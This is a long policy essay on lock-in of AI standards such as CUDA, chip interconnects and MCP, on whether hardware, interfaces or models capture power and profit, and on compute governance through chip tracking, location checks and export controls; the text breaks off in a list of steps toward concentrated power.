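Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for inferior products that stayed dominant in a laboratory market and found none. This is evidence that people can coordinate on a better option when switching is easy, but it is weaker evidence about typists or programmers, who would lose the benefit of years of training.

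### Which mistakes were avoidable

Economists use the term path dependence for the influence of earlier choices on later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis divide it into three degrees:

- In the first degree, an early choice lasts but does no harm. Arthur mentions a clock of 1433 in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise. Such clocks died out after about 1550, and nobody is worse off.
- In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. Gasoline cars overtook steam cars in the late 1890s. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam engine could be about as light as a gasoline engine and no more expensive to fuel. Even if steam would have been better in the long run, buyers in 1898 had no way to tell.
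- In the third degree, people knew of a better option and had a practical way to get it, but they failed to do so. Only this degree involves an avoidable error.

Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable errors are rare, because anyone who notices one can make money by fixing it. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David replies that his critics misjudge what the theory implies for policy. The critics are probably right that few cases meet their strictest definition, but this doesn't make the other cases harmless. A government that depends on a foreign company's standard is equally vulnerable whether or not anyone could have foreseen the problem.

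Early leads do not always grow, either. Sony introduced its Betamax video recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. But its paperback-sized cassettes at first recorded only an hour. VHS cassettes were larger and held more tape, and when RCA started selling four-hour VHS machines in 1977, they outsold Betamax within months. People still cite VHS as an inferior technology that won, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* does, but most buyers evidently cared more about recording time. In Arthur's terms, their preference was strong enough to outweigh Betamax's network, which was still small.

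### A working system against an official standard

TCP/IP, the set of protocols that carries internet traffic, beat a competitor that many governments supported. Researchers developed it in the 1970s with money from the US Defense Department, and their network, the ARPANET, switched to it in January 1983. The International Organization for Standardization had begun work on a rival set, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), in 1977. It published an overall design in 1984, but finished products were slow to follow. By then the University of California, Berkeley, was distributing TCP/IP to many universities as part of its version of the Unix operating system.

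In 1990 the US government began requiring federal agencies to buy networking products that supported OSI. TCP/IP already connected about 300,000 computers. Agencies could buy products that supported both and keep using TCP/IP. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

OSI was also more complicated, so the worse technology did not necessarily win. Still, OSI's defeat shows that official support can fail to make up for a late start. UALink has had a similar problem competing with NVLink.

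A standard can be locked in without giving anyone a chokepoint. Almost every computer network uses TCP/IP, but anyone may implement it without permission, so no company or government can withhold it.

### Thirty years of moving to IPv6

Replacing part of TCP/IP has been very slow. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, fewer than there are people. Its replacement, IPv6, was published in 1995 and uses 128-bit addresses, which will not run out in practice. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses was empty by February 2011, yet in 2025 only about half of Google's users connected to Google over IPv6.

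A computer that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. Early adopters of IPv6 therefore have to run both versions, and they can reach few additional computers by doing so. Network operators also conserve IPv4 addresses by letting many devices share one.

Staying with IPv4 is cheap enough that most companies can put off moving to IPv6. Amazon's cloud began charging half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address in 2024, or about $44 a year. A company with 1,000 addresses pays about $44,000 a year, which is less than the cost of one engineer. The internet might be better off if everyone moved at once, but each company saves money by waiting.

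### How converters weaken lock-in

Electricity had its own contest between standards in the 1880s. Thomas Edison's power stations produced direct current (DC), which they could deliver economically only over about a mile. Alternating current (AC) could travel much further, but cities had already installed DC wiring and motors. The rotary converter, a spinning machine that turns AC into DC, let utilities build large AC power stations without first persuading their DC customers to replace their equipment.

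Arthur's model can show how much a converter helps. Suppose it gives users of each technology a share c of the benefits of the other's network. The leader's advantage then shrinks to 1 − c of what it was, and the lead at which the market tips becomes

preference gap / (benefit per adopter × (1 − c))

With the original gap of 2 and benefit of 0.1, the results are:

| Share of benefits that the converter passes on | Lead that the winner must pass | Average number of adopters before the market settles |
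|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 441 |
| 50% | 40 | 1,681 |
| 90% | 200 | 40,401 |
| All | No lead is enough | Never settles |

A nearly perfect converter is far more useful than a mediocre one. A program that translates MCP messages should be nearly perfect, but AMD's tool for converting CUDA code is less reliable because the converted program may still need tuning.

Converters can also keep an old standard in use by removing the pressure to replace it. New York's electric utility did not end its last DC service until 2007. Address sharing has similarly kept IPv4 in use.

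### Four ways a choice compounds

An early choice can gain strength in several ways:

- **More users.** A railway benefits directly when connecting railways use the same track gauge, as *Path Dependence* explains.
- **Complementary products.** Movie rental shops stocked VHS tapes because customers had VHS recorders, which made the recorders more useful.
- **Accumulated skill.** Typists who had learned QWERTY wanted to keep using it.
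- **Later standards built on top.** The web and email both rely on TCP/IP.

These do not apply equally to the standards that AI depends on. The ratings below are judgments based on how each technology works.

| | CUDA | Links between chips | Agent protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users | Weak | Strong within a rack, weak beyond it | Strong |
| Complementary products | Strong: more than 1,000 libraries | Strong for Ethernet | Growing: thousands of MCP servers |
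| Accumulated skill | Strong, but coding agents may weaken it | Moderate | Weak |
| Later standards on top | Mixed | Growing: UALink over Ethernet | Growing: payments over A2A |

A company gains little when other customers choose the same link between chips, because its racks don't have to exchange data with theirs over NVLink. A large buyer can therefore choose a different link for its next data center fairly easily. Agent protocols, however, become more useful as more developers adopt them, because each new tool works with every assistant that supports the same protocol.

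Standards built on top of another can also reduce dependence on the one underneath. A researcher who uses only PyTorch, for example, does not depend on CUDA directly. Hand-written CUDA kernels increase dependence because they work well only with the layer below. Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" suggests that the model designs researchers choose can add to this dependence.

Better data could change these ratings. For CUDA, the most useful figures would be the share of AI code that calls it directly and what companies have paid to move off it. For chip links, researchers would need to separate customers who stay with Nvidia because its links are faster from those who stay because switching is expensive. For agent protocols, the missing figures are how many tools support only MCP and how much work agents do through it.

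### Have AI's standards settled?

CUDA has been the usual way to program AI chips for more than a decade, but the 2026 tests by Zang and colleagues and by SemiAnalysis suggest that its advantage can shrink quickly for particular uses.

Standards for linking chips have not settled, as the 2026 move from dedicated UALink switches to Ethernet showed. Agent protocols are even newer, and one of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), broke compatibility with older software only 20 months after its release.

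The same group can keep control of a standard even when new versions come out frequently. Nvidia has controlled all six generations of NVLink, and the same maintainers stayed in charge of MCP after its July version. The studies so far measure performance or adoption at one moment, and a few years of data are not enough to tell whether today's agent protocols will last as long as TCP/IP. MCP's name and basic format will most likely survive while its details keep changing, because its users can update software far more easily than typists could learn a new keyboard layout.

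### When to intervene

A government can influence a standard easily while the market is young, but it knows little then about which option is best. Later it knows more, but changing course is much harder. This problem is often called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

In the original example, the cost of making B win grows quickly with A's lead. Before anyone has chosen, a government could do it for about 11 points on average by paying only A's supporters, and just enough that they choose B. The payments would start at 2 points each and shrink as B's lead grew. If A already led by 1,000 adopters, the government would need to pay every new adopter about 100 points at first, and just bringing A's lead down to 20 would cost about 50,000 points.

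But officials who act early can easily pick the wrong technology. In the example where B becomes better after 30 adoptions, an official who tested both at the start would see 10 points for A and 4 for B, and would subsidize A. The American requirement to buy OSI products was both late and badly informed, because buyers were already choosing TCP/IP and OSI had seen little practical use.

Arthur sees problems with two ways to pay for experiments with less popular technologies. Later users could compensate the pioneers, much as they do under a patent, but competitors can easily design around a narrow right to compensation, and a broad one discourages others from exploring the same technology. The government could instead pay directly, but it would have to fund many experiments that lead nowhere. Subsidizing a technology that has fallen behind is also difficult, because a small subsidy has no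 effect and a large one can drive out the leader.

Governments can avoid some of this guesswork by making it easier to switch. They could pay for good converters, or require software they buy to run on at least two makes of chip. In the model, a converter that passes on 90 percent of the benefits lets about 90 times as many people adopt before the market settles, which gives everyone more time to find out which technology is better. Supporting two systems costs more in the meantime, and the requirement would rule out some products that use one chip's special features. For CUDA, such measures would have to work against 20 years of code and training. Standards for agents' identities and payments are still at an early stage, so governments could influence them much more easily, though they have little evidence yet about which designs work best.

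## Whether hardware and interfaces matter more than the best model

Chokepoints in chips and standards have led many writers to a broader conclusion, that controlling them matters more than having the best AI model. This view combines three claims that could be true or false separately:

1. The owners of hardware decide who can build capable AI.
2. The owners of interfaces, meaning the clouds, protocols and apps through which people reach a model, decide who can use it.
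3. Most of the profit goes to these two groups and not to the companies that develop models.

### Who can build capable AI

Sastry and colleagues published an influential version of the hardware claim in 2024. As Akimitsu summarizes it, computing power is unusually easy to govern because a government can detect it, measure it and deny it to a buyer, and because very few companies supply it. This claim is about what governments can control, so it doesn't establish that computing power matters more than everything else that goes into a model.

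A finished model is much harder to contain than a chip because it is a file. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, or 1.6 TB at one byte each, and a 10-gigabit connection can copy that in about 21 minutes. But whoever makes the copy still needs chips to run it. Holding the weights alone would take nine Blackwell accelerators, and serving millions of users would take far more.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. People often cite this short lag as evidence that hardware matters more than models, since a lead that lasts only four months is hard to profit from. But the lag is also evidence against that claim, because many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and have far fewer chips than their American competitors. If hardware alone decided who could build capable AI, these developers should be much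 further behind.

This is partly because better algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given result. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in two years and about 550 in five. That is fewer than the roughly 750 H100s that a foreign data center may rent to Chinese companies without an American license.

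However, the leading developers are also using more computing power. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the computing power used in training has doubled about every six months, which is a factor of 16 in two years. In two years' time, a developer with only 12,500 chips could match today's best model, but at that rate the leaders would be using the equivalent of 1.6 million. On these figures, control of hardware delays access to a given capability by only a few years, but has a more lasting influence over who has the newest capabilities.

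Followers also learn from leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff and training on their models' answers. The four-month lag therefore depends partly on how freely the leading developers publish and sell. *the api war*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, predicts that leading developers will increasingly keep their best models to themselves. If they do, the lag could grow without any change in who has the chips.

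Several developers have responded to the hardware problem by designing their own chips. Google has done so for a decade, and OpenAI announced a partnership with Broadcom in 2025. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional capacity on Google's TPUs, delivered from 2028 to 2031, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). These projects weaken Nvidia's position, but they don't undermine the claim that hardware matters more than the best model, because the new chips still need advanced factories, packaging and memory. AI models may help engineers design chips, as they already help port software, but finished designs still have to wait for factory capacity.

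### What the usage figures measure

Akimitsu's low HHI for model usage, about 1,150, may be weak evidence that models are interchangeable, because the data come from OpenRouter, which attracts developers who want to switch models easily. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that buy from a developer or a large cloud provider.

OpenRouter also counts the volume of text, not what customers pay for it. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of its activity, and American developers' models for 33 percent. Madrona's *Frontier No More?* puts the cost of one Chinese model, MiniMax M3, at about a fifteenth that of closed frontier models. If all the Chinese models were that cheap and all the American ones charged frontier prices, the Chinese share of spending would be only about 12 percent. The true share is probably higher because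 some American models are cheap too, but volume is still a poor guide to revenue.

Akimitsu gives an even lower index, about 490, for the organizations that released frontier models in 2025. This index counts releases, so a model that few people use adds as much as one that millions rely on. Neither index measures how many companies can build the most capable systems. At any time, only two or three developers may have models that can do the hardest tasks, even if dozens have models that can do the easy ones.

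The market is highly concentrated by country because nearly all frontier models come from the United States or China. The index based on developers' nationality was about 5,539 in 2026. Economists who study the model market also expect more concentration among companies. Korinek and Vipra (2025), whom Akimitsu cites, argue that large developers have lasting advantages in computing power, data and talent.

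*Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy paper on competition in AI, finds that business customers tend to use several developers at once, probably because they remember being locked into earlier technology. This limits how much any one developer can charge, but a customer that uses several models may still need the best one for its hardest work.

### Who can use it

Bellanca (2026), in *When Frontiers Do Not Convert*, makes a careful case for the interface claim. Bellanca, an economist at the University of Florence, argues that a society can gain access to better technology and still become less able to use it, if people can reach the technology only through closed channels. He scores each channel from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed) and weights the scores by how much use passes through each:

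openness = 1 − sum of (share of use × closedness)

Anthropic's sales are a rough example. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 11 percent of its revenue in 2023 and 48 percent in the first half of 2026. Suppose the marketplaces score 0.7 for closedness and Anthropic's direct sales score 0.2. Openness then falls from 0.75 to 0.56 without any marketplace changing its rules. Both scores are invented, and Bellanca does not score any real service.

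Bellanca also thinks that users need a way to get mistakes corrected, such as a right to audit a system or return to an earlier version. His basic model multiplies openness by a score for correction, so an open channel where mistakes are never corrected scores zero. A country that relies on foreign clouds can do only so much to open them through its own laws.

The marketplaces charge a lot for access to their customers. Anthropic's payments to partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year. If nearly all of that went to the three cloud companies, they kept about a third of the $7.8 billion their marketplaces brought in. Anthropic warns in the filing for its stock market listing that the cloud companies can also see its prices and could favor their own models.

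Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell Claude even though it competes with models they build or sell, which suggests that a good enough model can reach customers even when the interface owner has a rival to it. If Microsoft dropped Claude, its customers could still buy it from Amazon, Google or Anthropic. The claim that interfaces matter more than the best model is stronger where a customer has only one route, such as a phone's built-in assistant, or Slack for the company records stored there.

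### When the developer restricts access

Developers can also refuse access to their models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Even someone with plenty of chips and a subscription cannot use these functions, so for now the developer controls access. This control passes Fishman's test of asymmetry because OpenAI loses little by refusing. It may not last, since another developer could release an equally capable model within months.

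OpenAI had less success when it tried to cut off an important customer. In mid-August, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers models from several developers. On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

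OpenAI did not carry out the threat. It extended Cursor's access on November 12, and on December 2 it agreed to keep supplying the tool, now called Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the new deal includes Astra and stronger protections governing how customers may use the models and their output. OpenAI may have won those protections by making the threat, but neither company has published the terms.

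It is unclear why OpenAI relented. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wants more revenue before its own stock market listing, and that SpaceX may want OpenAI as a customer for its data centers. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If these guesses are right, OpenAI had some leverage from its model, but SpaceX also had some from a popular interface and a lot of hardware.

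A government can also control AI through the companies that develop it. Madrona reports that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models "went dark" on June 12, 2026 under a government export order. A state with authority over a developer can evidently stop access to a closed model overnight, much faster than it could stop a rival from building one. But it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Madrona invests in startups, which benefit when models are cheap and easy to replace, so it has a reason to stress the danger of relying on closed ones.

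### Where the profits go

The economist David Teece explained in 1986 why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s, but competitors with better sales and service networks overtook it, and EMI left the business within about a decade. Teece called such networks complementary assets, a term that also covers factories, brands and anything else needed to turn an invention into a product. These assets matter most when competitors can easily copy the invention.

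Teece separated generic assets, which anyone can obtain, from assets that are specialized to the invention. *Going Headless?* (2026), a paper on specialist AI companies, classifies computing power as generic because anyone can rent it. This is a serious objection to the idea that hardware owners will keep the profits. The objection holds for a small company that needs a few accelerators, but not for a developer that wants 500,000 of them during a shortage, or a Chinese company that needs a license.

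In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) applied Teece's ideas to AI by asking whether developers could keep their knowledge from leaking and whether newcomers needed assets that established companies could ration. They expected a few large companies to dominate, but suggested that a "rogue" technology giant might keep the market open by giving models away. Chinese developers have since done much of this.

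Other scholars have asked where profits go when many companies each supply part of a product. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark showed in *Design Rules* (2000) how fixed rules for connecting the parts let companies improve each one independently. Michael Jacobides and colleagues added in 2006 that a company does best when its part is hard to replace and several suppliers compete to supply the parts around it. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. Many companies could soon build compatible machines, but few could replace Intel or Microsoft, which earned much of the industry's profit.

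*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) predicts that AI will develop similarly, with profits moving to the chips below the models or the gateways above them, but only after protocols such as MCP stabilize. Until then, companies that combine several layers keep their advantage. MCP broke compatibility with older software in July 2026, so it has not yet stabilized.

Current profits seem to support the claim strongly. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ending October 25, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in its third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

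The trend is less favorable to the claim. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent a year later. Payments to partners took roughly another 17 percent. The company made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter. Customers paid Anthropic $28.6 billion over the two quarters after *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (April 2026) argued that "value does not reside in models" because cheap substitutes were available.

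The reasons for customers' loyalty are unclear. A group of customers that spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends about $900. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months but says switching costs last longer. If so, a developer can turn a brief technical lead into lasting revenue. But customers may be spending more simply because the models keep improving.

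Anthropic has taken on a lot of risk to get computing power. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than the $67.8 billion it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that overestimating growth by a single year could bankrupt the company.

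Nvidia carries a similar risk one step upstream. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and it attributes the latest increase mainly to memory contracts. The memory maker SK Hynix now has an operating margin of 80 percent, which is higher than Nvidia's. Profits in the hardware chain therefore depend on which part is scarce, and may shift again when new memory factories open.

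Investors expect model developers to earn much more in future. Anthropic reached a market value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). At 20 times annual profit, that value would require a profit of $100 billion a year, well above Anthropic's current annual revenue. Selling access to models may not bring in enough, and *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) considers other sources of income, such as royalties on a drug that a model helps to develop. High share prices are weak evidence of future earnings, though, because investors could be wrong about the whole industry.

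### Why chips and models raise each other's value

Chips and models are complements, so each is worth more when the other is better or more plentiful. Anthropic earned 50 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the first half of 2025, and $1.82 a year later. As its models improved, it could pay more for the same accelerator. Developers also want huge numbers of chips because larger training runs have kept producing better models. If that stopped, they would order fewer, and much of the shortage that makes Nvidia and SK Hynix so profitable would disappear.

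An example shows how the two kinds of profit are related. Suppose an hour of work on a chip costs $10 to supply, and customers will pay $100 for it if the chip runs the best model and $60 if it runs the second best. When chips are scarce, developers with the second-best model bid up to $60 for the hour. The leader also pays $60, charges $100 and keeps $40. When chips are plentiful, developers with the second-best model compete until they charge $10, so the leader can charge $50 and again keeps $40.

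The table gives the results for an hour with the best model. In the rows where the models are equal, every model is worth $100 to customers.

| | Chip supplier's profit | Leading developer's profit | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips, leader ahead | $50 | $40 | $0 |
| Scarce chips, equal models | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| Plentiful chips, leader ahead | $0 | $40 | $50 |
| Plentiful chips, equal models | $0 | $0 | $90 |

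The leader's profit depends only on how much better its model is than the next one, while the chip supplier's profit depends on scarcity. When the shortage ends, most of the supplier's profit goes to customers. Nvidia's huge profits therefore don't show that developers cannot make money. The example leaves out the cost of training a model, which the leader must recover from its $40 before a competitor catches up. It also assumes the chip supplier charges everyone the same price. A supplier that could charge the leader more would take part of the $40.

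The claim about hardware does not depend on the claim about profits, because cutting off the supply of an input does damage whatever its price. A fall in Nvidia's margins would not by itself end American leverage over China.

### What a short lead is worth

For routine office work, a model that is four months behind is often good enough. In cyber operations, the first user of a better model may gain an advantage that later users cannot. An attacker can exploit flaws that nobody else has found, and a defender with early access can repair them. By the time an open-weight model catches up, those flaws may already have been exploited or repaired. This is a reason to expect governments to care about the best model even if most businesses do not.

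A short lead could also matter a lot in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose business to its rivals if it fails. This is a commentator's reading, and companies list many dangers in such filings, but the plan could make a four-month lag matter more.

If AI assistance makes research three times as fast, a competitor that follows the same path four months later is 12 months behind at today's rate of progress. The gap in ability grows even though the lag is still four months. For this to happen, the leader needs enough chips to run its automated researchers and test their ideas. If experiments become the main limit on progress, the owners of hardware gain influence just when having the best model matters most.

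### Evidence that could settle the question

Each claim depends on a different assumption about how AI will progress.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Most likely to hold if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware owners decide who can build capable AI | Developers with few chips fall further behind | A developer with a few thousand chips matches the best models | Progress keeps requiring much more computing power |
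| Interface owners decide who can use it | A cloud company drops a leading model and keeps its customers | Customers follow the model to another service | Models are similar and switching services is costly |
| Profits go to hardware and interface owners | Prices for the best models fall close to the cost of computing | Developers earn high profits after the chip shortage ends | Competitors copy each advance quickly |

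The hardware claim is the best supported for the newest and largest models, at least for the next few years. The interface claim holds mainly for customers with only one practical route to a model. The profit claim describes 2026 fairly well but could prove wrong by 2030, since it depends partly on a shortage that new factories should relieve.

American controls on rented computing power will be an early test of whether hardware matters more than the best model. If Washington refuses most licenses for data centers that serve Chinese companies, and Chinese models are still only about seven months behind at the end of 2027, hardware probably matters less than supporters of the controls think. A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because American developers may also pull ahead by using their own models for research or by restricting access to them.

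## Chokepoints as a means of oversight and as a source of concentrated power

Governments could use control of AI hardware to improve safety as well as to compete with rivals. A government that decided an AI system was too dangerous to build would need a way to stop people from building it, and chips are easier to withhold than software or ideas. But the same control would let it deny computing power to a rival country, a small country or a critic at home.

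### Why computing power is easy to govern

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- It is detectable. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators draws about 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide.
- It is excludable. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, while anyone who has a model or an algorithm can copy it for others.
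- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and operations, so a law can set a numerical limit. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
- Few companies supply it, so a government has to watch or persuade only a handful of them.

These properties could let governments see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and two co-authors warn that such governance "could also introduce new societal risks".

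### The case for keeping supply concentrated

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The restraint he has in mind would work roughly like this:

1. Governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing.
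2. They move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers.
3. They track new chips from the factory, so that only those data centers receive them.
4. Monitoring devices or inspectors check that nobody is using the chips for banned training.
5. Governments restrict research that would make smaller training runs equally powerful.
6. Rival states verify one another's compliance.

People could keep using existing models, as long as none of those models was already dangerous.

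The third step is practical only because so few factories make advanced chips. Barnett therefore calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants export controls to help preserve it. At a minimum, he would keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections later. He also wants small buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of owning chips. This would make the chips easier to track but give the cloud companies more power.

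Barnett's argument conflicts with the usual advice to find more suppliers, but less than it first appears. It counts mainly against new production in countries that would refuse inspectors. A new TSMC factory in Arizona, for example, reduces the danger from a blockade of Taiwan and adds only one site to inspect.

He stresses training because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to find every small cluster that could run it, and there is no known way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Barnett thinks losing track of chips would be difficult to reverse, but that algorithmic improvements and model releases would be almost impossible to reverse.

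Better algorithms are probably the biggest threat to his plan. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls each year by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast rate. Monitoring large data centers would still be useful at the slow rate but nearly useless at the fast one.

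Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty could justify strict controls at almost any time, because officials cannot tell when they are acting too soon.

### Which hardware controls are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring chips, verifying claims about their use and enforcing rules. The table gives examples at each level of readiness.

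| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering work | Identity checks on cloud customers, a registry of chips, location checks in software |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them |

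Most of the tools ready for use suit a government dealing with cooperative companies. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide the training. An agreement between rival states would depend more on tools that do not exist yet. In one proposal, a developer would save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector could then rerun a short stretch of the training and check that it leads from one copy to the next.

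Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started now, they would be common between about 2032 and 2034, shortly before China might have usable EUV machines. Huawei's accelerators would still not have such counters unless Beijing agreed to a similar scheme.

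Ansari argues that governance hardware can work without being tamper-proof, as long as tampering costs a company more than compliance would and leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Nuclear safeguards work the same way. Even a government could not practically alter thousands of chips one at a time, but it might plant a flaw during design or manufacture that affected all of them.

Developers could also avoid attention by spreading a training run over many small sites. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one run, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 160 times larger than the largest of these models, so the method does not yet threaten oversight of the biggest models, but it is improving.

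### How to check where a chip is

Location checks are one of the more practical proposals. They rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. A server in a known place sends a random number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, so the server knows which chip has replied.
3. The server measures how long the exchange took.

The time sets a limit on the distance:

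greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Passing the messages through another computer would only add time, so a smuggler cannot make a distant chip seem close without extracting its key.

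A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. The check can confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, but it cannot prove that a missing chip is in China. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so an accelerator in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass.

Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security hardware that could support it.

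In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require safeguards against the diversion of exported AI chips. The House China committee describes it as a requirement for location checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act*. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42 to 0 in March 2026 is weaker than that description. It does not require location tracking or a remote off-switch, and it lets the Commerce Department waive some rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026). The department could choose inspections instead, and it would have up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill asks for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, which could give a smuggler time to prepare.

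The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On November 30 it said that companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations. According to Eastland, the tracking bill is due to go into the same defense bill as the MATCH Act, so it will probably become law.

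### How oversight tools could become weapons

At present, a ban on chip sales does not affect the chips a country already has. If a country buys the same number of accelerators every year and each lasts five years, it would still have 80 percent of its capacity a year after a ban. If each chip needed a new license every month, however, the country could lose nearly all its capacity within a month. One design that Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1 percent of its normal speed when its license expired.

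Barnett's version of location checks would have much the same effect. He wants future chips to work only if they can prove where they are, so whoever runs the servers that confirm a chip's location could disable the chip by refusing to confirm it.

Foreign buyers have noticed the danger. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip and referred to American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. If buyers think Washington could switch off their data centers, they have another reason to choose Huawei, and the chokepoint will weaken faster.

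Smaller countries have less choice. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, distinguish a "Compute South", whose data centers have chips better suited to running models than to training them, from a "Compute Desert", which has no significant AI computing. Countries in both groups have little influence over how others develop AI. A policy of renting chips through a few large clouds could give them cheap access, but it would also let a foreign company or government cut them off.

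The same tools could threaten people inside the controlling country. Ansari reports a warning by Sastry and colleagues that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a registry of chips. Such a registry would show them which companies and universities had enough computing power to matter. An American dispute shows that a government may pressure a developer over how people can use its models. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that the White House, despite its dislike of regulation, took a regulatory approach to Anthropic, which had refused to remove protections on its technology. That dispute was not about chips, but a power to license computing would have given the White House more leverage.

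Power would still be concentrated if chips were left unregulated, because a few companies already own much of the world's AI computing capacity. Their executives could misuse it too, and without oversight the public might not find out. The risk from government control also depends heavily on who can inspect, challenge and overrule the officials in charge.

### From supply control to lasting control

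The worst outcome would be a government or group that used its control of chips to gain political power that nobody could later take away. It would have to complete five steps:

1. It controls most of the world's advanced computing power.
2. It keeps others from getting enough computing power for years, despite smuggling, rentals and substitutes.
3. As a result, its AI becomes much better than anyone else's.
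4. It turns this advantage into power that others cannot resist.
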